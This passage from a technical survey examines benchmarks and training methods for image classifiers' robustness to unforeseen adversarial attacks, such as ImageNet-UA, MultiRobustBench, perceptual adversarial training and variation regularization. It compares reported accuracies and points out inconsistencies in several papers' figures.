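Raising the L-infinity limit from 4 to 32 increased the score under L-infinity attacks from 72.1 to 88.1, but the mean score under held-out attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Choosing among these networks by the usual L-infinity test would therefore have favored the ones that generalize worst. Lower accuracy on clean images explains only part of the drop in the held-out score, which fell by 25% while clean accuracy fell by about 16%. Even the score under attacks limited by another norm, L2, fell by more than 30 points.

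Moderate adversarial training still tripled an ordinary network's score on held-out attacks. L2 training raised the score to 50.7, about half of what a defender who knew the attacks in advance would get.

Adding more attacks to the training did not close the gap. Kang and colleagues trained networks on L-infinity and Elastic attacks together. One of these networks correctly labeled about 90% of the attacked training pictures, but on new pictures it was right 35% of the time under L-infinity and 74% under Elastic. A rerun with a different random seed gave 47% and 44%. Networks trained on L-infinity alone reached 74% under that attack, and those trained on Elastic alone reached 76% under theirs. The joint networks had overfitted, meaning they had learned the training pictures rather than a rule that carries over to new ones. This happened mainly with large distortions.

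### ImageNet-UA

In 2023 Kang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark for the full 1,000-class ImageNet. The rebuilt benchmark, ImageNet-UA, has 19 attacks. They count 18 as new, including reworked versions of their earlier Fog, Snow, JPEG and Gabor attacks.

Every attack follows the same recipe. A function $A$ takes a picture $x$ and a list of hidden parameters $\delta$ and draws an altered picture $A(x,\delta)$. The attacker then searches for the most damaging parameters:

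$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(\theta,\,A(x,\delta),\,y\big).$$

The search uses ordinary projected gradient descent, except that the gradient is computed one step further back, from the pixels to the parameters that produced them. The norm limit applies only to the parameters, so the pixels can change a great deal.

The Pixel attack makes a picture look coarser by moving the pixels in each block toward their average. In a simplified example, a block has four pixels with brightness 100, 150, 200 and 50, which average 125. Setting the block's parameter to 0.4 moves every pixel 40% of the way to the average, so the block becomes 110, 140, 170 and 80. This one small parameter changes two of the pixels by 30 levels, far more than the usual L-infinity limit of 4 or 8 allows.

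Eight core attacks determine the score. Kang and colleagues chose them for variety and because they remain effective against models of all sizes. The other eleven are for tuning a defense and for fuller evaluations. The attacker has full access to the model, and a defense may neither hide its gradients nor make use of the core attacks during its design. Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy, or UA2, is the model's mean accuracy over the set $\mathbf A$ of core attacks, each at a fixed medium strength $\varepsilon_A$:

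$$\mathrm{UA2}=\frac{1}{|\mathbf A|}\sum_{A\in\mathbf A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f).$$

UA2 is plain accuracy, whereas UAR divides accuracy by what a defense that knows the attack in advance achieves. Instead of making that adjustment, Kang and colleagues checked that people could still recognize the attacked pictures. Four people labeled each picture, and the majority's answer counted. That answer was right for 95.4% of clean pictures and about 91% of attacked ones. People did worst on the Glitch attack, labeling only 80.2% of pictures correctly and marking 16% as corrupted or ambiguous. They chose from a list that contained the right answer, which is easier than choosing among 1,000 classes, as the classifier must. The study therefore supports the claim that the pictures remain recognizable, but its 91% is not a fair target for a classifier.

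The next table compares these human results with those of three classifiers. DINOv2 is a large vision model from Meta, trained on unlabeled pictures with no adversarial training. The other two are versions of ResNet-50, a much older and smaller standard network. One was trained on L-infinity changes of up to 8 levels and the other on L2 changes.

| Core attack | What the attacker adjusts | People | DINOv2 | ResNet-50, L-infinity | ResNet-50, L2 |
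|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Values in the compressed picture | 93.4% | 14.3% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Elastic | A field of small shifts that warps the picture | 92.0% | 42.6% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Wood | Waves that draw rings like wood grain | 91.4% | 39.7% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Glitch | Color shifts within horizontal bars | 80.2% | 17.7% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Kaleidoscope | Colors and borders of overlaid polygons | 93.0% | 46.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
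| Pixel | Coarseness of each block | 92.6% | 17.2% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Snow | Brightness of each snowflake | 90.0% | 14.2% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Gabor | Placement and strength of striped noise | 93.4% | 29.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

DINOv2's eight scores average 27.7%, the highest UA2 in the 2023 paper. It labels 86.1% of clean pictures correctly. An undefended ResNet-50 has a UA2 of 1.6%, compared with 10.0% after L-infinity training and 13.9% after L2 training.

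Kang and colleagues conclude that L2 training is the stronger baseline, but on these eight attacks its whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack. Without JPEG, the L2 version averages 10.2% and the L-infinity version 10.4%. The recommendation may well be right, since L2 training also came out ahead in the earlier six-attack test on ImageNet-100. Still, a different choice of core attacks could have erased the difference in 2023.

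In the 2023 experiments, the UA2 score rose from 7.9% to 10.0% when the L-infinity training limit increased from 4 levels to 8. This doesn't contradict the earlier decline, which began only beyond 8.

DINOv2's first place is less secure than it looks in the table. Under the standard gradient attack with an L-infinity limit of 4, the model kept 15.3% accuracy. When Kang and colleagues used AutoAttack, a stronger package of attacks that adjusts its own step sizes, accuracy fell to 0.0%. For the ResNet-50 with L-infinity training, switching to AutoAttack lowered accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%.

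The weaker attack's results already suggested that its search had stalled on DINOv2. When the attacker's limit grew fourfold, from 2 levels to 8, DINOv2's accuracy fell only from 16.7% to 14.4%, while the ResNet-50's fell from 46.8% to 23.9%. UA2 relies on the same standard search, so a better optimizer might reduce the 27.7% considerably. The runner-up, a vision transformer trained on L-infinity changes, scored 25.8%.

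### Random snow and designed snow

Each attack can also run with random parameters, which makes it more like bad weather or a faulty camera. An undefended ResNet-50 has 55.2% accuracy under the random versions and 1.6% under the optimized ones. For the network with L2 training, the figures are 43.2% and 13.9%. A benchmark of random corruptions would therefore rank the undefended network higher, even though it is far less accurate against optimized attacks.

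Random search produces much weaker attacks than gradient search. In one comparison, a random search with 1,000 tries per picture left a model at 74.1% accuracy, while a gradient search brought it down to 7.2%. An attacker without access to the model can instead optimize pictures against another network and hope that they also fool the target. Kang and colleagues tested this with pictures optimized against ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, a newer network, labeled 67.7% of them correctly, compared with 74.7% for random versions of the attacks and 12.2% when the attacker could use ConvNeXt-V2-tiny's own gradients.

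UA2 therefore describes an attacker with full access. The transfer results fit the 2021 paper's hope that companies can defend private models.

### MultiRobustBench

Like ImageNet-UA, MultiRobustBench (2023) measures robustness to attacks outside a defense's training, but it puts more weight on the worst case. Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended models on CIFAR-10's small photographs, using nine attack types at 20 strengths each. Three of the attacks limit changes by the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, and two are versions of JPEG. ReColor remaps a picture's colors, while Elastic and StAdv move its pixels. The ninth limits changes by LPIPS, a distance computed from a network's internal features that follows human perception more closely than the norms do.

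The main measure is the competitiveness ratio. For each attack type and strength, Dai and colleagues train small ResNet-18 networks specifically against that attack. The ratio is the tested model's accuracy divided by the average accuracy of these specialized networks, times 100. The average-case score is the mean ratio over all 180 settings plus the clean images, and the worst-case score is the lowest ratio.

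Suppose specialists reach 80% accuracy under a mild warp and 20% under a severe one, while the model under test reaches 80% and 2%. Its ratios are 100 and 10, averaging 55 with a worst case of 10. UAR would give it 82, because UAR adds up the accuracies before dividing, so the mild setting dominates. The competitiveness ratio gives every strength equal weight, so a collapse under strong attacks remains visible.

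A network trained on three norms with extra data and a method called noise generation had the best average score, 67.76. The best worst-case score was 3.30. Because specialists can't exceed 100% accuracy, this ratio means that at least one attack in the set leaves the model with at most 3.3% accuracy. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a program that answered "cat" to every picture would be right 10% of the time under any attack and would have a higher worst-case score than all 16 defenses.

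The MultiRobustBench website has separate leaderboards for the average and the worst case, and different models lead the two rankings in the 2023 paper. The three best models by worst case ranked fourth to sixth by average. They also had the lowest clean accuracy of the 16 models, about 72%, compared with 88.9% for the leader by average.

Some changes to training moved the two measures in opposite directions. When Dai and colleagues trained a network longer on LPIPS attacks, its average score generally rose and its worst-case score fell. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average under every training method they tried, but with LPIPS training it clearly lowered the worst results under StAdv and ReColor.

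Attacks that move pixels were the hardest. The best ratio any model achieved, averaged over all 20 strengths, was 38.48 under Elastic and 50.35 under StAdv. Dai and colleagues don't explain why, but it is probably partly because none of the 16 models had trained on such attacks. Moving a sharp edge by one pixel can turn black pixels white all along it, a large change in brightness that a person would hardly notice.

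In the longer training runs, Elastic was the only attack whose worst-case ratio fell. Dai and colleagues tried adding Elastic pictures to the training, but the curves looked much the same.

They also report a stability constant, which should reveal sudden drops in accuracy between attacks of similar difficulty. They measure difficulty by the specialists' error rate and compare each training attack with test attacks whose difficulty is within 3 percentage points. The constant is the largest difference in accuracy between such a pair, divided by their difference in difficulty. For the leaderboard models trained on attacks, it ranges from about 458 to 5,823.

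Accuracy can't differ by more than 100 points, so if both quantities are in percentage points, a constant of 5,823 must come from two attacks whose difficulty differs by less than 0.02 points. Much of the constant's size comes from dividing by such a small difference, so it is a poor guide to how far accuracy drops.

### Is the worst-case score too severe?

The strongest settings on MultiRobustBench go well beyond the limits used to train most of the models. L2 changes reach 2.5, five times the typical training limit of 0.5. L-infinity changes reach 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 brightness levels, roughly three times the usual training limit. L1 changes reach 30, nearly four times the training limit. Because the worst-case score is the minimum over 181 settings, a single extreme setting can determine it.

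Dividing by the specialists' accuracy softens this, since a model isn't penalized for failing where even the specialists fail. But it also makes the score sensitive to small differences in accuracy when the specialists do badly. If they reach only 20% at some setting, a model with 0.6% accuracy gets a ratio of 3% and one with 2% gets 10%, so a difference of 1.4 points would more than triple the worst-case score.

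Even so, the failures also occur in less extreme settings. The best ratio under Elastic, 38.48, is an average that includes the mildest warps. ImageNet-UA provides a separate check, because its human study used the same medium strength as UA2. The table gives the lowest of the eight core accuracies for several ImageNet-UA models.

| Model on ImageNet-UA | Clean accuracy | UA2 | Lowest core accuracy |
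|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 76.1% | 1.6% | 0.0% (JPEG, Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity training | 54.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, undefended | 87.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% (JPEG) |
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity training | 76.1% | 22.3% | 2.5% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ViT-base, L-infinity training | 76.8% | 25.8% | 8.1% (Kaleidoscope) |
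| DINOv2, undefended | 86.1% | 27.7% | 14.2% (Snow) |

People recognized 93% of the Kaleidoscope pictures, yet that attack reduced the accuracy of both adversarially trained ResNet-50 models almost to zero. So although the exact value of 3.30 is probably due in part to harsh settings, the wide gap between average and worst case also appears at attack strengths that people handle easily. DINOv2 is the exception, though the search may not have worked well against it.

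### What held-out attacks can stand in for

The share of unseen settings in a benchmark can overstate how new its attacks are to a defense. According to Dai and colleagues, the defense with the highest average score on MultiRobustBench saw only 16 of the 181 settings (8.84%) in training. Another 45 are larger versions of the three norm attacks it trained on, and the remaining 120 come from six attack types absent from its training. Its score of 67.76 therefore mixes robustness to new attack types with robustness to larger versions of familiar ones.

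Some attacks also overlap. In 2019 Kang and colleagues found that attacks based on different norms give highly correlated results, whereas Elastic and Fog have little correlation with those attacks or with each other. A defender may therefore learn less from testing against ten similar attacks than against three different ones.

Scores also depend on which attacks the benchmark designers choose. Kang and colleagues included Fog in their early average and moved it to the eleven extra attacks in 2023. Dai and colleagues leave Snow, Fog and Gabor out of their ranking because other attacks suit CIFAR-10 better. They also leave out simple changes to the whole picture, such as a hue shift, because they consider them too weak. If designers pick attacks that still defeat current models, scores will be low. That is reasonable in a test meant to expose weaknesses, but it means that a UA2 of 27.7% is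 not a forecast of accuracy under a newly invented attack.

Half of the core attacks on ImageNet-UA (JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor) had been public in some form since 2019, so they were no longer strictly unforeseen. Kang and colleagues forbid defenders to train on the core attacks, but a designer who tries ten ideas and publishes the one with the highest UA2 has still used those attacks to choose a defense. Designers reduce this problem if they tune only on the eleven extra attacks.

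The design of the tests also limits which attacks and defenses they can cover. On ImageNet-UA, every attack has to be a smooth function of its parameters so that a gradient can pass through it, which excludes attacks such as a pirate filming a television screen. Dai and colleagues accept only models that give the same output every time and run no optimization while classifying, because their gradient attacks may not measure the robustness of other models correctly. This is sensible for accuracy, but it excludes many of the defenses that change at test time, which the 2021 paper had called for.

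These limits matter more for good scores than for bad ones. A model that withstands all eight core attacks might still fail against another, whereas a very low score under Kaleidoscope certainly shows a failure to generalize to at least one harmless-looking change.

### Do larger and pretrained models generalize better?

On ImageNet-UA, general progress in computer vision helped even without adversarial training. ConvNeXt is a family of image networks whose second version added self-supervised pretraining, in which a network first learns from pictures without labels, and a new normalization layer. Kang and colleagues compared both versions at three sizes:

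| Parameters | UA2, ConvNeXt-V1 | UA2, ConvNeXt-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| About 28 million | 5.1% | 9.8% |
| 89 million | 9.7% | 14.9% |
| 198 million | 10.6% | 19.1% |

ConvNeXt-V2 scores higher than the first version at every size, although the comparison can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the new layer. Larger models also generally score higher, but the gains shrink as size increases. The still larger ConvNeXt-V2-huge scored 17.7%, slightly below the 198-million-parameter model.

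CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training photograph into another and adds little computation, raised ResNet-50's UA2 from 1.6% to 6.1% and its clean accuracy from 76.1% to 78.6%. L2 training achieved more than twice CutMix's UA2 but lowered clean accuracy by 20 points. Gains from the two approaches can also add up. ConvNeXt-V1 with 89 million parameters scored 9.7% undefended, while a ConvNeXt of that size with L-infinity training scored 22.3%.

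Dai and colleagues found that size had the opposite effect. They trained four ResNets of increasing depth on CIFAR-10, and the two smaller ones, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, generally had higher competitiveness ratios than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. This held for LPIPS, L2 and L-infinity training and for training on three norms together. They suggest that larger networks overfit more to the attack types they see. With LPIPS training, however, the larger networks tended to have better worst-case results under StAdv and ReColor.

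Results from a third set of experiments favor the larger models. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers 40 pretrained networks with 5 to 90 million parameters. The researchers adapted them to six small datasets, including aircraft, flowers and satellite images, and trained every network against L-infinity changes of up to 4 levels. They measured accuracy on clean pictures, under each of the three norms, and under common corruptions such as blur and noise.

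After full training for 50 epochs (passes through the data), the best large network averaged about 66% over all datasets and conditions, the best medium-sized one 55%, and the best small one 53%. Results in different conditions were also more closely correlated among large networks (mean rank correlation 0.85) than among small ones (0.61).

The guide's 23 perturbation types are less varied than they may seem. Twelve are AutoAttack variants, four for each norm, and the other eleven are random corruptions. Training used L-infinity attacks, so the four L-infinity variants were not a new kind of attack. The set contains no optimized warp, color shift or snow. Random corruptions are a weak substitute for these, because an undefended ResNet-50 outperformed a defended one on random snow but collapsed on optimized snow.

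The three findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies differ most in their starting points. Dai and colleagues trained their ResNets on CIFAR-10, a small dataset, while the guide's networks had been pretrained on large datasets. A large network trained on little data can more easily overfit to its training attack. The ConvNeXt models in the ImageNet-UA size comparison were not trained against any attack, so they could not overfit to one. The guide's networks were trained against an attack, and the larger ones still did better, which suggests that adversarial training does not by itself cancel the benefit of size once a network is well pretrained.

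Pretraining on attacked pictures has a narrower use. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, networks pretrained this way took the top three places after only five epochs of further training, and again when the researchers adjusted only the last layer. With 50 epochs of full training, the best of them came ninth out of 80, and a ConvNeXt with ordinary supervised pretraining came first.

None of these experiments varies size and pretraining separately in adversarially trained models and then tests them on optimized warps, the attacks on which defenses did worst in MultiRobustBench. Under ImageNet-UA's Elastic attack, the undefended ConvNeXt-V2-large kept 39.1% accuracy and DINOv2 kept 42.6%, while ConvNeXt-base and ViT-base with L-infinity training kept 23.8% and 26.3%. This hints that broad pretraining may protect most against the kind of change that norm training handles worst, but the models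 differ in too many ways for a clean comparison.

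## Image defenses built to cover unseen attacks

One way to prepare for unseen attacks is to choose a better set $S$ for adversarial training. Researchers have tried combining several norms or including every change too small for people to notice. Other methods add a penalty to the training loss or alter the training pictures. Most of these methods improve accuracy on held-out attacks, though the gains are often smaller than they appear from the headline numbers.

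### Training on several norms together

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) compares three ways to train one classifier against L1, L2 and L-infinity changes. The average scheme attacks each training picture once per norm and trains on all three results. The maximum scheme, which Tramèr and Boneh's joint models also used, trains only on the most damaging result. In both schemes, the three attacks run independently of one another.

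Their own scheme, multi steepest descent, combines the norms inside a single attack. At every step it computes one candidate change per norm, moves each candidate back within its limit, and keeps the one with the highest loss:

$$\delta_p=\Pi_p\big(\delta^{t}+v_p(\delta^{t})\big)\ \text{ for each norm } p,\qquad \delta^{t+1}=\arg\max_{\delta_p}L(\theta,x+\delta_p,y).$$

Here $\delta^t$ is the change after $t$ steps, $v_p$ is the most damaging small step under norm $p$, and $\Pi_p$ is the projection onto that norm's limit. Suppose the L-infinity candidate raises the loss to 1.2, the L2 candidate to 1.5 and the L1 candidate to 1.1. The attack keeps the L2 candidate, which has the highest loss, and computes the next three candidates from it.

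The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. The last column is the share of pictures that a classifier labels correctly under every attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Maximum | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
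| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

If every attack found the worst change within its limit, the maximum scheme would already train on the worst change overall, so its low score suggests that the attacks don't always find the worst change within their limits. Which of the two simpler schemes does better depends on the dataset. On MNIST, the maximum scheme reached 42.1% and the average scheme 34.9%, while multi steepest descent reached 58.4%. Multi steepest descent was also easier to tune. About 40% of its MNIST runs exceeded 50% accuracy, while only a tenth of the maximum scheme's runs exceeded 40%.

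These classifiers were trained on all three norms, so their scores don't measure robustness to unseen attacks. Maini and colleagues ran one small test of this on MNIST, leaving L2 out of the training, and accuracy under a gradient-based L2 attack fell by only 2%. But the test was mild. It used an L2 limit of 2, and Croce and Hein's formula implies that a network that is linear around the picture, if protected up to Maini and colleagues' limits of 10 for L1 and 0.3 for L-infinity, is already protected up to an L2 limit of about 1.73.

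Training on a second norm helped very little against more varied attacks. In 2019, Kang and colleagues trained ImageNet-100 networks on L-infinity and L2 attacks together, which took twice the computation of L2 training alone. The best mean UAR on the six held-out attacks rose from 50.7 to 50.9.

### Training on changes people don't notice

Perceptual adversarial training replaces the list of norms with one broad set of image changes. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) wanted to train on every change that people can't see. No program can compute that set exactly, so they approximated it with LPIPS, a distance based on a network's internal features.

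To compute LPIPS, a program runs two pictures through an image network and records the activations, the numbers that each layer outputs. At each position in a layer it rescales the list of activations to length 1. It then adjusts for the size of the layers and joins everything into one long list $\phi(x)$. The distance is

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\lVert\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert_2.$$

Suppose a picture produces two activations, 3 and 4, at a single position. Rescaling turns them into 0.6 and 0.8. A second picture with activations of 6 and 8 rescales to the same values, so its distance from the first is 0. A third with activations of 4 and 3 rescales to 0.8 and 0.6, at a distance of about 0.28 from the first. The measure therefore depends on the relative sizes of the activations and does not depend on their overall strength.

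The training objective is the usual one with a different limit on the attacker:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\tilde x)\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\tilde x,y)\Big].$$

The inner search is harder than with a norm because a neural network determines the shape of the allowed region. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack therefore lets the search leave the region with a penalty. It maximizes the loss minus $\lambda\max(0,\,d(x,\tilde x)-\varepsilon)$, so the penalty is zero inside the limit and grows with distance outside it. For testing, the attack tries up to five values of $\lambda$ and moves the final image back inside the limit if necessary. For training, Laidlaw and colleagues use a faster version that raises $\lambda$ on a fixed schedule and skips this correction.

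In a check of LPIPS against human judgment, participants saw an original picture and an attacked version for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether the two were the same or different. They gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, which covered seven attacks at three strengths. LPIPS distances computed with AlexNet, an early image network, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers.

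That is strong evidence, but the correlation compares averages for each attack, so LPIPS could still misjudge individual pictures. The study also measured whether people notice a change at a glance, but a noticeable change, such as snow on a stop sign, doesn't necessarily change what the object is.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested networks on ImageNet-100 against five attacks: L-infinity, L2, JPEG, a recoloring attack and StAdv, which moves pixels. They tried two versions of the defense, one that computes LPIPS from the features of the network being trained and one that uses a fixed AlexNet. The last column of the table below gives accuracy under the Lagrangian attack.

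| Training | Clean accuracy | All five attacks | Mean over unseen attacks | Lagrangian attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 0.5% | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 12.3% | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| One of the five, chosen at random each step | 78.6% | 0.9% | none unseen | 0.2% |
| Perceptual, own features | 72.6% | 32.5% | 46.4% | 2.4% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet features | 75.7% | 25.5% | 44.7% | 1.6% |

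The AlexNet version has about the same clean accuracy as L2 training but withstands all five attacks on twice as many pictures. A recoloring and a small warp that are equally hard to see have very different sizes under the norms, so a limit large enough for both would ruin the training. Their sizes are similar under LPIPS, so one moderate limit can cover both.

The comparison between perceptual training and union training is closer on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet-100. On ImageNet-100, the only union scheme Laidlaw and colleagues had enough compute to run was random choice among the five attacks. On CIFAR-10, they could also run the maximum scheme, which withstood all four test attacks on 21.4% of pictures, with 84.0% clean accuracy. Perceptual training with the network's own features scored about the same, at 21.9% and 82.4%, in a quarter of the training time and without using any of the four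 attacks. The AlexNet version withstood all four attacks on 27.8% of pictures, but its clean accuracy was only 71.6%.

### Why the perceptual attack still succeeds

The drop from 32.5% to 2.4% comes from an attack that searches the same set of image changes the defense trained on. The size of that set explains part of the drop. The Lagrangian attack succeeded on nearly every picture that L2 changes or StAdv could break, and on others that neither could. The 32.5% figure therefore applies to attacks that each search only part of the set.

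The quality of the search matters even more. Laidlaw and colleagues built a second perceptual attack that works like projected gradient descent. It left the best network at 29.2% accuracy, while the Lagrangian attack left it at 2.4%. Both attacks had the same LPIPS limit, so the difference of almost 27 points comes from the Lagrangian attack's better optimization.

Accuracy likely drops under the stronger attack because training relied on the fast search, which misses many of the worst changes, although the experiments don't isolate this cause. A mismatch between the distances used in training and testing can't be the main reason, because the AlexNet version used AlexNet features in both and its accuracy still dropped from 31.1% under the weaker attack to 1.6% under the stronger one.

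The five attacks may also not have been entirely unseen. Dai and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the LPIPS attack was the strongest in the test and that its region contains much of what the other attacks can produce. By their formal definition, an attack counts as unforeseen only if it can produce everything the training attack can and more. Perceptual training did not use the five attacks themselves, but the region it trained on largely covers them.

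ImageNet-UA gives a harder test, because people can plainly see its wood grain, polygons and snow. On a 100-class version, Kang and colleagues compared methods by UA2, the mean accuracy under eight held-out attacks:

| Training (ResNet-50, 100 classes) | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7% | 3.2% |
| L-infinity | 79.7% | 17.5% |
| L2 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| Perceptual | 75.0% | 26.2% |
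| Perceptual with variation regularization | 69.4% | 29.5% |

Perceptual training beats L2 training by 1.2 points here. In the same paper's main text, the best norm-trained score is 22.6%, which would make the advantage 3.6 points, but the full results in the appendix list 25.0%. In the earlier test on five mostly invisible attacks, the advantage in mean accuracy was about 7 points (46.4% against 39.5%). Perceptual training also keeps more clean accuracy than L2 training. But the 2021 call was for defenses against changes people can see, and perceptual training has only a small advantage against those.

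### Penalizing features that move

Variation regularization adds a penalty to adversarial training. Dai and colleagues derived it from their bound, which ties the extra loss under a new attack to how far the attacker can move the classifier's features. The objective is

$$\min_{f=g\circ h}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}L(f(x'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2\Big].$$

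The first term is the loss from ordinary adversarial training. The second is $\lambda$ times the largest distance the program can find between the features $h$ of two attacked versions of the same picture. In the main experiments, these features are the network's final scores for the labels. If the first term is 0.5, the distance is 3 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. The network can lower this total by giving similar scores to every version of the picture.

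Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without the penalty. In the next table, "training attack plus StAdv" is the share of pictures that a network still classifies correctly under both attacks. The last column adds recoloring and larger L2 and L-infinity changes to those two attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Training attack | Training attack plus StAdv | All attacks |
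|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| L-infinity with penalty | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| L2 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| L2 with penalty | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |

The penalty does not reduce accuracy under the training attack, and it helps most under StAdv, which is very different from attacks bounded by either norm. With L-infinity training, it lowers clean accuracy by about 10 points. It also helps less on harder data. On CIFAR-100 with L-infinity training, it raised accuracy under all attacks from 2.4% to 3.5% but lowered clean accuracy by 6 points.

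The penalty looks much better when combined with perceptual training on CIFAR-10. At an LPIPS limit of 0.5, perceptual training alone withstood all four attacks on 2.1% of pictures. Adding the penalty with $\lambda=0.1$ raised this to 24.9%, while clean accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. Accuracy under the Lagrangian attack, the original method's main weakness, rose from 2.2% to 29.7%.

That result depended heavily on the penalty's weight. With $\lambda=0.05$, accuracy under all four attacks was only 3.7%, and nearly all the gain appeared when the weight doubled, so a designer could easily miss the right setting. The gain was also uneven across attacks, with accuracy under StAdv rising from 5.8% to 44.9% while accuracy under L-infinity and L2 changes fell by about 7 points each.

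At the larger LPIPS limit of 1, the penalty raised accuracy under all four attacks only from 27.8% to 28.8%. The gain on ImageNet-UA was also modest, from 26.2% to 29.5%, and clean accuracy there fell by 5.6 points. On CIFAR-10, however, Dai and colleagues had found that adding the penalty to perceptual training reduced clean accuracy little or not at all.

### Generated noise, mixed pictures and more data

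Divyam Madaan, Jinwoo Shin and Sung Ju Hwang published the meta noise generator in 2021. It trains a classifier against several norms, using a generator that learns which noise to add to the training images. Kang and colleagues report in the main text of their 2023 paper that it reached 51.1% UA2 on CIFAR-10, up from 21.4% for what they call the best norm-trained baseline.

The appendix of the same paper contradicts that baseline. It lists a network trained on L-infinity changes at 39.8% and gives the generator's gain as 11.3 points, the difference between 39.8 and 51.1. The 21.4% belongs to a network listed as trained on L2 changes of up to 2, but that network probably received much weaker training than its label indicates. Its clean accuracy is 95.5%, almost the same as the undefended network's 95.8%. Elsewhere in the paper, L2 training with half that limit lowers clean accuracy to 82.3%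 and reaches a UA2 of 45.8%.

The table lists these results alongside others on the same CIFAR-10 benchmark. L-infinity limits are in brightness levels out of 255, and L2 limits are on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UA2 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| L2, limit 2 (the doubtful baseline) | 95.5% | 21.4% |
| L-infinity, limit 8 (appendix baseline) | 86.5% | 39.8% |
| L2, limit 1 | 82.3% | 45.8% |
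| Meta noise generator | 88.9% | 51.1% |
| L-infinity, limit 4 | 89.3% | 37.3% |
| L-infinity, limit 4, with PixMix | 91.4% | 45.1% |
| L-infinity, limit 8 | 84.3% | 41.4% |
| L-infinity, limit 8, with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |
| L-infinity, limit 4, with 50 million generated pictures | 92.4% | 51.5% |
| L2, limit 0.5, with 50 million generated pictures | 95.2% | 51.2% |

The noise generator gains 5.3 points over the network that scored 45.8%, rather than nearly 30. The method still looks useful, because it has better clean accuracy than that network, and a network that combined it with extra data had the best average score on MultiRobustBench.

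PixMix blends training pictures with intricate images such as fractals. Without adversarial training, and on a smaller network, it reaches a UA2 of only 15.0%. Adding it to L-infinity training raises UA2 by 7.8 points at a limit of 4 and by 6.0 points at a limit of 8. Clean accuracy also rises, by 2.1 and 2.8 points, and few methods for unseen attacks improve both measures.

The test may favor PixMix somewhat, because several core attacks lay patterns over a picture, as PixMix does. Kang and colleagues report only the average across attacks for these networks, so it is unclear whether the gain extends to warps and pixelation.

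Kang and colleagues had already found in their 2019 tests that augmentation without attacks helped. AugMix, which randomly combines simple alterations of a picture, raised a ResNet-50's mean held-out score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. Pretraining another network on about a billion images raised its score from 13.4 to 19.0. Both results were far below that of L2 adversarial training.

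Adversarial training with more data worked at least as well as the specialized methods. A diffusion model, a kind of image generator, produced the 50 million images, which made the training set about 1,000 times larger than CIFAR-10. With them, plain L-infinity training matched the noise generator's UA2 and had 3.5 points more clean accuracy. The training recipes differ, so the table doesn't show exactly how much the data contributed. UA2 is also an average, so it could hide worst-case losses like those that synthetic images caused on MultiRobustBench.

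### Separate learners in 2025

*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce the conflict between norms by training separate copies of the network, one on L-infinity changes and another on L2 changes. A third can train on clean pictures. The final classifier is a running average of the copies' parameters, so it is no larger than an ordinary network. After an initial period of separate training, the method resets the copies to this average every five epochs to keep them from drifting too far apart.

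On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the version with two norms kept 86.9% clean accuracy, 46.2% under L-infinity attacks and 65.1% under L2 attacks. Multi steepest descent reached 82.9%, 46.1% and 59.0% on the same measures. Wang and colleagues report "union" scores of 55.7% and 52.5% for the two methods, but these are averages of the accuracies under the two norms. The share of images that withstand both attacks can't exceed the lower of the two accuracies, so it is at most 46.2% for the two-norm version and 46.1% for multi steepest descent. On a larger network, the new method leads more clearly under L-infinity attacks, with 53.3% against 46.7%.

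On the full ImageNet, the method beat ordinary adversarial training by about one percentage point under L-infinity attacks and by less than two under L2 attacks. Its accuracy on clean images was also about a point higher, so it eases the trade-off between norms a little without the usual loss of clean accuracy.

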